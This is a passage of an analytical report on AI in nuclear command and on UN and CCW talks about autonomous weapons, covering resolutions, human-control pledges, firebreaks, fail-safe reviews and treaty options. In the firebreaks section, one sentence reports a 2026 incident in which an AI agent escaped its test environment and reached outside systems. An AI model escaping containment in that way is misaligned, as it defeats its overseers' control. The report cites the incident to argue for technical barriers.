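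RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, summarized their explanations in January 2026. Russia considered it premature to discuss the issue in the General Assembly before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves. Waiting for those states would let them postpone the discussion indefinitely. They know their own systems best, but a nuclear accident would also kill people in countries that had no say. The five recognized nuclear powers already have a forum for such talks, the P5 process. In July 2026, the European Leadership Network was still urging them to set a common agenda there on human control and on how warning systems treat AI-generated assessments.

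The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for nuclear command. They were right, since the preamble mentions benefits for disarmament but not the possibility that better software could expose a false alarm. But no paragraph forbids a state from using AI that way, so the three governments would not have lost any capability. The sponsors could have met the objection by adding a sentence, though that may not have changed any votes.

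The United States also objected to UN work on military AI in general. At the same session, it voted against a broader resolution on AI in the military domain, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that American diplomats said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Britain, France and China neither opposed that resolution nor abstained on it, so they apparently objected to the nuclear text rather than to the UN discussing military AI.

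China abstained on 80/23. RSIS says its reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear powers but does not give them in detail. A year earlier, Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China probably did not abstain over the principle itself.

Pakistan, by contrast, found the resolution too narrow, arguing that AI also creates nuclear risks outside command systems. India's missile strike near Pakistan's nuclear command centers in May 2025 supports this point, since 80/23 would not apply to such missiles. Pakistan also said that the sponsors had overlooked differences in how states manage their command systems and how much they disclose about them. A state with a small arsenal may have good reason to disclose less, because an enemy that learned how few people or communication links connect the leader to the weapons would know what to attack.

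### What happened in 2026

Under the fourth operative paragraph, the First Committee took up the subject again in autumn 2026. On October 19, the Indian representative, Manish Tewari, said at the UN that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). His statement puts India closer to the principle than its abstention had suggested, but he supported the narrow version, which covers only the decision to use the weapons.

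Jiji Press (2026) reports that on October 27 the committee voted 150 to 7, with 25 abstentions, to adopt Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons. The report does not mention AI, and it is unclear whether the committee also adopted a successor to 80/23.

The Japanese resolution refers to the failure of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, which ended in May 2026 without consensus. Any language on AI in the conference's drafts therefore never became an agreed commitment. Before the conference, a group of senior figures from Europe, Russia and North America had suggested that the five recognized nuclear powers issue a joint statement there supporting fail-safe reviews.

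Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said later in the interview that both sides agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved.

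If humans have to be involved in any military decision, a ship's gun could not fire at an incoming missile on its own, but it could if the rule applies only to major operations, and so could most autonomous drones. Bessent did not define "major", but a nuclear launch is certainly major, so the understanding covers it under either version. It does not clearly cover the radar label, because a person, the president, would still make the decision.

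Bessent did not present the understanding as a nuclear agreement. He separately described a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted moderate regulation for safety, as quoted in Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

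There is no written statement of the understanding, which is a step back from 2024, when outsiders could compare the Chinese and American texts. If Chinese officials remember the conversation differently, no agreed wording exists to settle the matter.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed to a written declaration that day, but none of its four points is about AI. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. AI in early warning would be a natural topic for that dialogue if it takes place.

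In the United States, the 2022 pledge is a policy that a later administration can drop without asking Congress, while a law would be harder to undo. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills that aim to preserve human accountability, judgment and skills as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress had passed neither by late November. Frudd describes the bills as concerning modern warfare in general, so how much they would add for nuclear command depends on their detailed provisions.

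### Barriers, reviews and more time

The Arms Control Association proposes technical talks among nuclear-armed states about automated firebreaks, which would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak limits what software can do, regardless of what a leader has promised about the final decision. In the radar example, the software could display its label on a screen but would have no connection for raising an alert level or sending an order.

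During the alarm of June 3, 1980, such a barrier could have kept the airborne command post in the Pacific on the ground once NORAD had ruled out an attack. But requiring a separate human decision would also delay takeoff in a real attack, and the procedure exists to save time. Each firebreak involves this trade-off, so states would probably accept one before a launch order much more readily than one before a defensive precaution.

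The European Leadership Network wants several layers of firebreaks to keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their authorized role. It cites a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and reached outside systems. The incident shows that a developer's confidence in a model's behavior is a poor substitute for a barrier, though the network acknowledges that it does not show a language model could break into nuclear command. Even a perfect barrier would not stop the mistaken label from convincing the president, because people would pass it along.

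The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Space Security and Stability* calls on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards against unauthorized, inadvertent or mistaken use of nuclear weapons, including use after a false warning. It suggests internal fail-safe reviews, which could find weaknesses in those safeguards, as one way to do this. The group's main argument is that a state can start a review by itself, without a negotiation, a treaty or any inspection by others.

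For AI, the European Leadership Network wants reviewers to test whether someone could corrupt the data or outputs, whether it is clear who is responsible, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. It also wants states to repeat the reviews as the technology changes. A model that passed one year may have new training data or a new connection the next. In the radar example, a good review might reveal before any crisis that the software's training data included no falling rocket bodies.

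These reviews are limited because each state examines itself. Commanders may resist findings that would slow their forces down, and other governments will usually not learn what the reviewers found or whether anyone acted on it. The Arms Control Association's proposal for regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits, would go further, but it would require much more openness than these governments have accepted.

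In January 2022, the five recognized nuclear powers, including Russia, stated that each intended to maintain and further strengthen its national measures against unauthorized or unintended use of nuclear weapons. Últimas Noticias' *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear* prints the full statement, which does not mention AI. A government could review AI as one of these measures without conceding anything new in principle.

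Taking weapons off high alert does not require a definition of AI. If crews needed 24 hours to make missiles ready, they could not launch them half an hour after a radar track was mislabeled as an attack, whether a person or a machine made the mistake. Officers would have time to wait for the track to end and see that nothing had landed.

De-alerting is also one of the least popular safeguards among governments whose forces it would affect. India has proposed a yearly resolution on "reducing nuclear danger" since 1998, with de-alerting as one of its aims. In 2025 it passed the Assembly by 117 votes to 50, with 11 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will. It won about as many votes as the AI resolution but drew more than five times as many opponents. The comparison is rough because governments may have objected to other parts of India's text. Still, it is consistent with the suspicion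 that states resist a safeguard more strongly when it would change how their forces operate.

A serious argument against lowering alert levels is that a state that had done so might rush to raise its level again in a crisis, and its rival might take this for preparation for an attack. If one side could get ready in 12 hours and the other in 24, the slower side would be exposed for half a day. Missiles in silos are the most vulnerable during that gap. A state with submarines safely at sea has less to fear because it could still retaliate later. Lower alert levels therefore work best when both sides can restore readiness at a similar speed and have forces that would survive in the meantime.

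### A treaty, or a ban on development

The treaty proposed in the Rome Declaration would depend on what "reckless" means. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk. If the treaty used the word in this sense, it would give governments a reason to test their software less, because a government that had hardly tested its software could argue that it did not know about the risk. Negotiators could avoid this by listing banned uses. For example, they could prohibit software from sending a merged warning to a leader unless officers can also see what each sensor detected.

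Such a clause would deal with the radar example directly, which would also make it hard to negotiate, because governments would have to discuss how their warning systems work. The European Leadership Network expects a treaty to take time and suggests starting with voluntary measures. States could exchange their national principles on human control, announce exercises that involve autonomous systems, and set up dedicated procedures for communicating about AI incidents. The network's model is the Vienna Document, under which European and other states exchange military information and give notice of major military activities.

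Lawfare goes further and proposes a ban on the research and development of semiautonomous and fully autonomous AI-enabled nuclear weapons. The five permanent members of the Security Council would lead the negotiations. The most extreme weapon it describes could identify a target and fire on it without human approval, and another could fire on its own after a person had assigned it a target, but neither is known to exist.

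This proposal would apply earliest, since it would stop work on a weapon long before anyone could deploy it. But it is narrower in scope, because a ban limited to weapons would not cover software that labels radar tracks. A ban on all AI with a possible role in a launch would be very hard to define, because the same image recognition can find a flooded village or a missile launcher. The term "semiautonomous weapon" would also need a careful definition, since the ban is aimed at the decision to fire, not guidance, and existing missiles already guide themselves to their targets once a person has ordered the launch.

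The case for acting early rests on how states react to each other. In a hypothetical Lawfare scenario set in 2050, Russia and China have automated parts of their nuclear forces, and the Pentagon abandons its human-in-the-loop pledge in order to keep up. North Korea deploys missiles that can launch themselves when sensors detect the shock wave of an attack. The mechanism is plausible because a government keeps a unilateral pledge only as long as it considers the risk acceptable. A ban would be easier to negotiate before the first deployment, when no state would have to give up weapons it already has, provided that states trust each other not to continue the research in secret.

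### Whether the pledges cost anything

Critics can argue that leaders give up very little by pledging human control over nuclear weapons because, as far as Shanahan could tell in 2025, no nuclear-armed state intended to let a machine decide whether to use them.

Military interest in AI lies mostly in tasks that come before a leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and the pledge by Biden and Xi does not apply to those tasks. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the New Delhi think tank Observer Research Foundation, reproduces a comparison of American, Chinese and Russian discussions of the subject. Writers in all three countries see uses for AI in early warning, decision support and targeting, and Russian sources also mention planning for retaliation. These discussions are not evidence that such systems are in service.

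The same think tank sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because political leaders keep tight control over the weapons. Tewari's UN statement therefore probably required no change in Indian plans. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could start relying on AI recommendations. A government could then keep its promise even though software influenced the outcome.

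The pledges have some value as restraints. If an automated threat gives a government extra leverage, as the experiments with British participants suggest, a government that publicly renounces it gives up a little of that leverage. The pledge also makes it more embarrassing to build such a system later. The narrow pledge addresses the worst case, in which a machine launches by itself and nobody is there to notice that the track is an old rocket.

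RSIS makes the best case that resolution 80/23 is the start of a norm, an expectation about proper conduct that can influence states without binding them. On this view, four of the five recognized nuclear powers voted no to avoid the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. If the resolution meant nothing, they could have ignored it or voted yes.

This inference is weaker than it looks, because the United States, Britain and France all asked for recorded votes on more than a dozen other texts at the same session, many about nuclear disarmament. They may have opposed 80/23 as much because of a general dislike of such resolutions, or of the disarmament language in its preamble, as because of any fear of a norm on AI.

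Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control. The United States, Britain and France had done so by 2022, China joined the United States in doing so in 2024, and India followed at the UN in 2026. But so far the later texts contain less detail about what officers have to check and what leaders have to know, when they should contain more if a norm were taking hold. The 2022 pledges cover actions that inform a decision, the 2024 statement covers only the decision, and the 2026 understanding covers "major military actions" and exists only in what officials have said about it.

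Norms can take longer than four years to develop, and a short statement of principle can last for decades. Ronald Reagan said in 1984 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly adopted the statement in 1985 (Ozimek, 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). The five recognized nuclear powers repeated it in 2022, and Trump, Xi and Putin did so again in Shenzhen. Since 1985, the Soviet Union has dissolved and several arms control treaties have ended, most recently New START, which expired in February 2026. Nuclear powers can therefore keep agreeing on a principle while the limits on their weapons disappear.

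A government would better show that it means a pledge by publishing how the pledge works. The Pentagon could state whether labeling a missile track counts as an action "critical to informing" the president, without revealing sensor data or codes. If labeling counts, the pledge already requires a person to approve the label, and a fail-safe review could test whether that person sees anything except the software's own conclusion. If it does not, the widest national pledge on record would allow the error in the radar example.

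## Texts and negotiations on unmanned weapons

Governments have agreed in far more detail on unmanned weapons than on nuclear command. On September 4, 2026, after three years of work, the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system and measures to keep its use lawful. Russia and the United States joined the consensus. Eleven weeks later, the convention's members could not agree to turn the text into law.

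### Two versions of the two-tier approach

Under the two-tier approach, a treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The Red Cross would ban unpredictable weapons and weapons designed or used to target people directly, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. A ban that covered only design would let an army send a drone built to hunt vehicles after soldiers on foot. All other autonomous weapons would fall in the second tier and face limits on targets, duration, area and scale, which are also in the joint UN and Red Cross appeal.

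These limits are meant to keep the weapon in a situation that its user understands. A drone flying at 60 kilometers an hour can reach any point within 2 kilometers in two minutes. A commander can check most of that area, about 13 square kilometers, for civilians shortly before launch. In half an hour the drone can reach about 2,800 square kilometers, which is too large an area for any commander to check.

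France and the Red Cross disagree about what the CCW group's text achieved. France told a preparatory meeting in September that the text confirms an approach with prohibitions on one side and regulations on the other, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Red Cross wrote in a working paper that the group had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

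The Red Cross is right about the first tier. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes that the text restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. However, that law already forbids their use. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but did not make it into the final version.

The second tier is much closer to what the Red Cross wants. 日本時事新聞 reports that states should operate these weapons under a responsible human chain of command and suitably limit the operation's scale, duration, area and types of target. They should also ensure, as far as feasible, that people can stop or disable the weapon, and guard against biased data and automation bias. Responsibility for using the weapon cannot pass to a machine.

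Human Rights Watch says that in the last days of negotiations, Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text also now refers only to humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. Part of the idea of predictability remains, since the measures, according to the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. But a user can understand roughly what a weapon will do without being able to explain why its software picked one object over another.

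### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Red Cross defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The CCW definition has more conditions. Paragraph 25 of the group's report describes a combination of weapons and technical components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The lawyer Aurel Sari analyzes this definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

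The word "identifying" was controversial. A draft that delegates debated in September 2025 mentioned only selecting and engaging a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. By December, the draft in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) also included identifying one. Adding this verb can narrow the definition. For example, if intelligence officers load pictures of 12 particular trucks into a drone and the drone decides which one to hit, the software selects the target, but the officers arguably identified it.

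The CCW text also requires that the attack can kill, while the Red Cross's wording covers any use of force. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch stated for the record that "is capable of" applies to the whole definition, including the manner of attack, which narrows this difference. A drone that can destroy a truck can kill the driver, so it meets the requirement even if the truck it hits today is empty. He added that neither what engineers designed a system to do nor its main function matters.

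Weapons fall outside the definition when the people who plan or carry out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. In den Bosch explained that the target can also be a specific group, such as a formation they have identified. If they name only a category, such as tanks, and the software chooses which objects in it to attack, the definition still covers the weapon.

Sari worries that the phrase "operating together" is too loose. An earlier draft required components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a military weather station whose data a missile battery can use but does not need. The chair said the new phrase has the same meaning, but Sari doubts this. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target today and another tomorrow, and a program that analyzes the data may serve many weapons. All these sensors and programs might then count as parts of an autonomous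 weapon and need the legal review that treaty law requires for new weapons. Such reviews could be useful if they led lawyers to examine targeting software like Maven, but Sari thinks it's unclear whether governments intended this.

### Control and human judgment

Both texts require human control as a way to comply with humanitarian law. The CCW text treats human judgment the same way, so it would require very little supervision of a weapon that could comply with very little. The Red Cross's ban on targeting people, however, would apply even if the machine made no mistakes.

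Governments can read the CCW wording very differently. Italy told the September meeting that people can exercise judgment and control directly or indirectly. Russia said that each state should decide the forms and methods of control. Turkey stated for the record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also stated that "must" in the text reflects only obligations that each state already has.

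An officer who watches a live image and approves each strike would satisfy all of these readings. An officer who chose the search area in the morning and went off duty before the drone found anything might still satisfy the loosest one. The United States praised the passage as a critical advance. That is a real change from an earlier session, when Russia and the United States objected to references to human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. But they may have accepted the passage partly because it leaves so much open.

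### Three weapons under the two texts

| Weapon | Red Cross proposal | CCW group's text |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's anti-missile gun in automatic mode | Allowed, with limits | Covered by the definition; allowed, with limits |
| Drone that follows a tank its operator chose | Not an autonomous weapon | Outside the definition; unclear if the drone also has a search mode |
| Small drone that searches for people | Banned | Covered by the definition; allowed if the user can obey the law of war |

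The ship's gun is meant to stop missiles, but the CCW definition covers it if it can also hit a piloted aircraft, because it could then kill someone. Neither text would ban it, because it follows fixed rules, it fires at objects, and a sailor can switch it off. The limits on its use would matter mainly in crowded places. In the open ocean, a captain under missile attack could leave the gun in automatic mode. Near an airport like Bandar Abbas, where the Vincennes shot down an airliner, the captain might have to narrow the gun's permitted targets or use automatic mode for only a few minutes.

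The drone that locks on to a tank is outside both sets of rules because a person chose the tank and when to attack it. Small changes to the operator's role can bring it under them. The drone is still outside the CCW text if the operator selects a column of five tanks and lets the software choose among them, since the operator identified that column. But it becomes an autonomous weapon if he tells it to attack any tank on a certain road.

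A drone that can both search for targets and follow one marked by its operator is harder to classify. Under the capability test, it is an autonomous weapon even when its operator only uses it to follow a marked tank. The exclusion, however, depends on what the operator decided in that attack. In den Bosch said that states should read the two passages together and consistently, but that does not settle which one takes precedence. Many drones in Ukraine could raise this question, because software that can recognize vehicles for terminal guidance is already part of what a search mode needs.

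The CCW definition might not cover the Russian drone that exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. People had chosen the station, and its propane tanks could count as a specific group of targets. Existing law would still forbid deliberately attacking civilians there.

The two approaches differ most on the small drone that searches for people. The Red Cross would ban it regardless of its accuracy. Under the CCW text, a commander could argue for using it for ten minutes, within one square kilometer, against a trench occupied only by enemy soldiers. The commander would still have to account for soldiers who surrender or lie wounded, whom the law protects. The drone would have to recognize them, or someone would have to be able to call it off.

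A requirement that an attack can be called off "as far as feasible" could allow weapons that nobody can call off. The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so nobody could have called them off after launch. An army could argue that this was the only feasible design under heavy jamming. The Red Cross has a stricter rule, which requires that someone can supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. Such a drone would break that rule even if it attacked only empty trucks. The rule would constrain Ukraine and Russia more than the ban on targeting people, because jamming is the main reason both are automating their drones.

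### From informal meetings to an agreed text

The CCW's members decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years. In 2016 they set up the expert group, which is open to all members and has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

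More detailed work began in 2023, when the members told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). "Instrument" can mean a treaty or a set of guidelines, so governments that disagreed about the goal could still work on the same draft. They spent 30 days in formal meetings on it over three years.

Support for negotiations grew during those years. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states favored negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. Those 70 make up 55% of the membership, enough to win a vote in a forum that decides by majority.

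The final text disappointed many of these states. Austria said a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. Both still wanted to proceed to a binding protocol. The convention's most recent protocol dates from 2003 and covers explosives left behind after a war.

### The October vote

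On October 29, 2026, the General Assembly's First Committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

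The resolution leaves open what kind of instrument states should adopt, so a government that wants only guidelines could vote for it. Campaigners still often cite its 163 votes as support for a treaty. Anews reports that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries expressing support for a treaty during the November conference. That number is lower partly because more than 60 UN members are outside the CCW and so had no vote in Geneva. Even so, the figure of roughly 95 to 100 is a better measure of how many governments want binding rules.

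Opposition has also grown a little. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reports that the Assembly passed a resolution on the same subject in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. That resolution called only for two days of informal consultations in New York, so it required less of the governments that voted for it.

### The review conference of November 2026

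Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went to the conference in Geneva with a proposal for one year of negotiations on a protocol. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the responsible committee, had proposed two years. The United States wanted a non-binding document and five years to write and review it.

| Proposal | What the expert group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
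|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The conference opened on November 16 and stalled the same day. Russia would not let observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate in the usual way. International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites a report that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end and that no other state supported this. Because the agenda also needs consensus, Russia's objection alone could block it. The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and could not formally review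 how the convention's existing protocols were working.

Much of the bargaining moved to closed meetings. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president because several non-member states had been excluded from the negotiations, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Guardian. Diplomats told the newspaper that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while American delegates had looked for a text everyone could accept. The session ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, November 21.

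Russia's last objection was to the word "negotiate". Under the adopted decision, the expert group is instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", as quoted in Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that the members agreed to "elaborate" an accord and did not commit to binding rules.

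日本時事新聞, working from the final document, reports that the mandate also calls for the instrument to set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to these weapons and how states should implement them. The group will consider whether that law needs to be codified and developed further. In its report to the members in 2028, it will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will first meet from March 1 to 5, 2027. The members also endorsed the text of September 2026 as the basis for this work.

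*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and that the Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward. Both descriptions are right compared with the old mandate, which only required the group to list the elements of an instrument. The Red Cross had asked for a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The members did not agree to one, and the Red Cross said that states had missed an opportunity.

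The choice of verb probably matters less than the campaigners fear. The 2023 mandate did not use the word "negotiate" either, and delegates still bargained over every line. It matters more that a government can spend two years drafting and then refuse to make the result binding. Time is also short, because the group used 30 meeting days to produce the elements and now has 20 to produce the whole instrument, including the parts it could not agree on before.

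### Who opposed a treaty

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as the main opponents of binding rules. The Guardian's account, as Antena 3 summarizes it, also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

The longer list seems wrong at least about France. France had said in September that the new mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, although it would accept whatever could win consensus. International Business Times UK cites an American radio report that put France and Germany among at least 50 countries calling for a strict timetable for binding rules. Turkey does belong on the list, since its delegate said in September that the group's work should not be a step toward a binding instrument. Japan's position is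 less clear. In 2024 it told the UN that it wanted effective rules, not legally binding ones, and at the September 2026 meeting it asked for rules that everyone could accept.

China said in September that it supported developing rules and hoped for a mandate acceptable to all, but it abstained on the resolution in October. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted in the Straits Times, calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". It has little downside for China as long as Russia and the United States block a treaty. The conference did not vote on a protocol, so no record shows how China or any other country would have voted.

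### The arguments against binding rules, and the replies

Russia said in September that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions. The United States agreed in a working paper before the conference that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when armed forces use them properly.

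In September the American delegation had itself listed questions the expert group had not had time to settle, including how existing rules apply to the use of these weapons and when states should review modified systems. If a manufacturer updates a drone's recognition software every week, for example, lawyers might have to review every update as a new weapon, only the first version, or any version that performs differently in tests. A government can believe that existing law applies without knowing which of these the law requires. Austria warned that different national answers to such questions could undermine the law.

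But unclear law can be clarified without a treaty, perhaps by an agreed commentary. The case for new law is strongest for the Red Cross's ban on targeting people. Existing law allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants, with or without a machine's help, so no interpretation of it will produce that ban.

A second objection is that it is too early to fix definitions in law. The United States said the need to avoid covering too much or too little had long hindered agreement on a definition. India said at the same meeting that the technology is still changing fast, and warned against stigmatizing it. The United States prefers a non-binding document partly because governments could revise it as weapons change and apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it.

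This objection is weaker than it was a year ago, now that the group has agreed on a definition, but paragraph 25 has gaps that would matter more in a binding text. Vague wording in a guideline leads to arguments among experts, while in a treaty it could lead one government to accuse another of a violation over a drone's unused search mode. Switzerland said it was open to combining binding and political commitments, which is a possible solution. A protocol could contain the bans and the duty to keep control, while guidelines that states update every few years could cover testing and software.

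Opponents also fear that rivals would stay out, because a protocol binds only the states that accept it. 日本時事新聞 raises this concern about Japan's neighbors. North Korea and Russia voted against the October resolution, and China abstained. If all three stayed out, the newspaper argues, Japan would have obligations while the weapons around it remained unregulated. The week before the conference, North Korea boasted of a new torpedo system with AI.

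The CCW reduces this problem. Under Article 7, when a country that has not accepted a protocol takes part in a war, the states that have accepted it stay bound toward each other, which implies that they are not bound toward the outsider. If North Korea stayed out of the protocol, Japan could therefore join without being bound by it in a war between them. But the protocol would then protect nobody in the kind of war that seems most likely. Article 7 also does not help against a country that joins and cheats, and how well that danger can be handled depends on whether anyone could detect the cheating.

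How much a country gives up also depends on the rule. Most second-tier rules require what a careful commander would do anyway, such as keeping a weapon away from towns. Ukraine could probably keep using Hornet drones against military trucks if people limited the area and time of their use and could call them off. It would have to give up drones that hunt soldiers on foot and drones that nobody can call off. Antena 3 lists Ukraine among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one, so its government seems to think it could tolerate such limits, or that they would hurt Russia more.

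### Ways around the consensus rule

Supporters of a treaty don't have to wait until 2028. Stop Killer Robots (2026) suggested before the conference that states could use another procedure in the convention if they failed to agree on a mandate, and Panama said in September that Article 8 was worth exploring. Under that article, any member can propose a new protocol, and a conference has to meet if a majority agrees, so the 70 members that support negotiations would be enough. But members must adopt a new protocol the same way they adopted the convention, by consensus, so a single member could probably still block it.

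The General Assembly has no such veto, and a majority there could start treaty negotiations, as one did for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. But many governments that want rules on autonomous weapons are reluctant to take this route. South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate in September, but warned in the same speech against moving the subject out of the CCW. South Korea and India also warned against splitting the work among several forums, and Russia called discussion outside the CCW counterproductive. An Assembly negotiation could therefore start with many fewer than 163 supporters.

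A group of willing states could also write a treaty outside the UN, as others did for cluster munitions in 2008. They could include the ban on targeting people, which neither Russia nor the United States would accept in Geneva. The treaty would be clearer but weaker, since the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons would not join. It might still affect those countries if their allies refused to host or buy banned weapons, as campaigners hoped would happen with landmines.

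Threatening to leave the CCW may be as useful as leaving it. Belgium warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. Russia says the CCW is the best forum, and it can block a protocol there. If a majority seriously prepared to negotiate in New York, Russia would have to choose between a text it had helped to weaken and a text written without it. The majority has not done so yet, and the new mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait two more years.

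Voluntary declarations also avoid the veto, because each government decides whether to sign. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about as many countries supported a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Their absence counts against the argument that non-binding texts keep the major powers involved.

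More than 50 countries have endorsed a separate American declaration of 2023, which calls for safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of the declaration resembles what the CCW group agreed three years later. Governments can use voluntary texts, which do not bind them, to try out wording that they will accept later in a more formal setting.

The UN's own non-binding texts are in some ways broader than the CCW's. In its first resolution on military AI, in December 2024, the General Assembly affirmed that international law applies at every stage of an AI system's life, according to UNODA. The 2026 CCW text dropped references to development and to international law beyond humanitarian law. UNODA also reports that the UN's disarmament research institute has prepared a field manual of land, sea and air scenarios, with questions to help lawyers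 judge how the law applies to autonomous weapons in each. Such a manual could help lawyers answer some practical questions sooner than a treaty would.

### National rules and company guidelines

The best-known national rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. As revised in 2023, it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain weapons before development and again before use, but the directive does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon.

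Of the same three weapons, the directive requires senior review only for the drone that searches for people, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. The ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision doesn't need the review, nor does the drone that follows a tank its operator selected. The rule reflects much the same intuition as the Red Cross's proposal, that software which chooses people deserves more suspicion than software which shoots at missiles, but it lets officials approve weapons that the Red Cross would ban.

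The Pentagon can adopt or change a directive on its own authority. Congress has added some oversight through a December 2024 defense law, which requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. Senator Mark Kelly's 2026 bills on human accountability would go further if Congress passed them.

Japan told the UN in 2024 that it does not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement. That commitment would still allow many weapons, since even a drone that searches for people has someone who launches it. The United States and India have suggested that states tell each other how they apply the rules at home. This would be a modest confidence-building measure, but it would at least show whether two governments mean the same thing by "human judgment".

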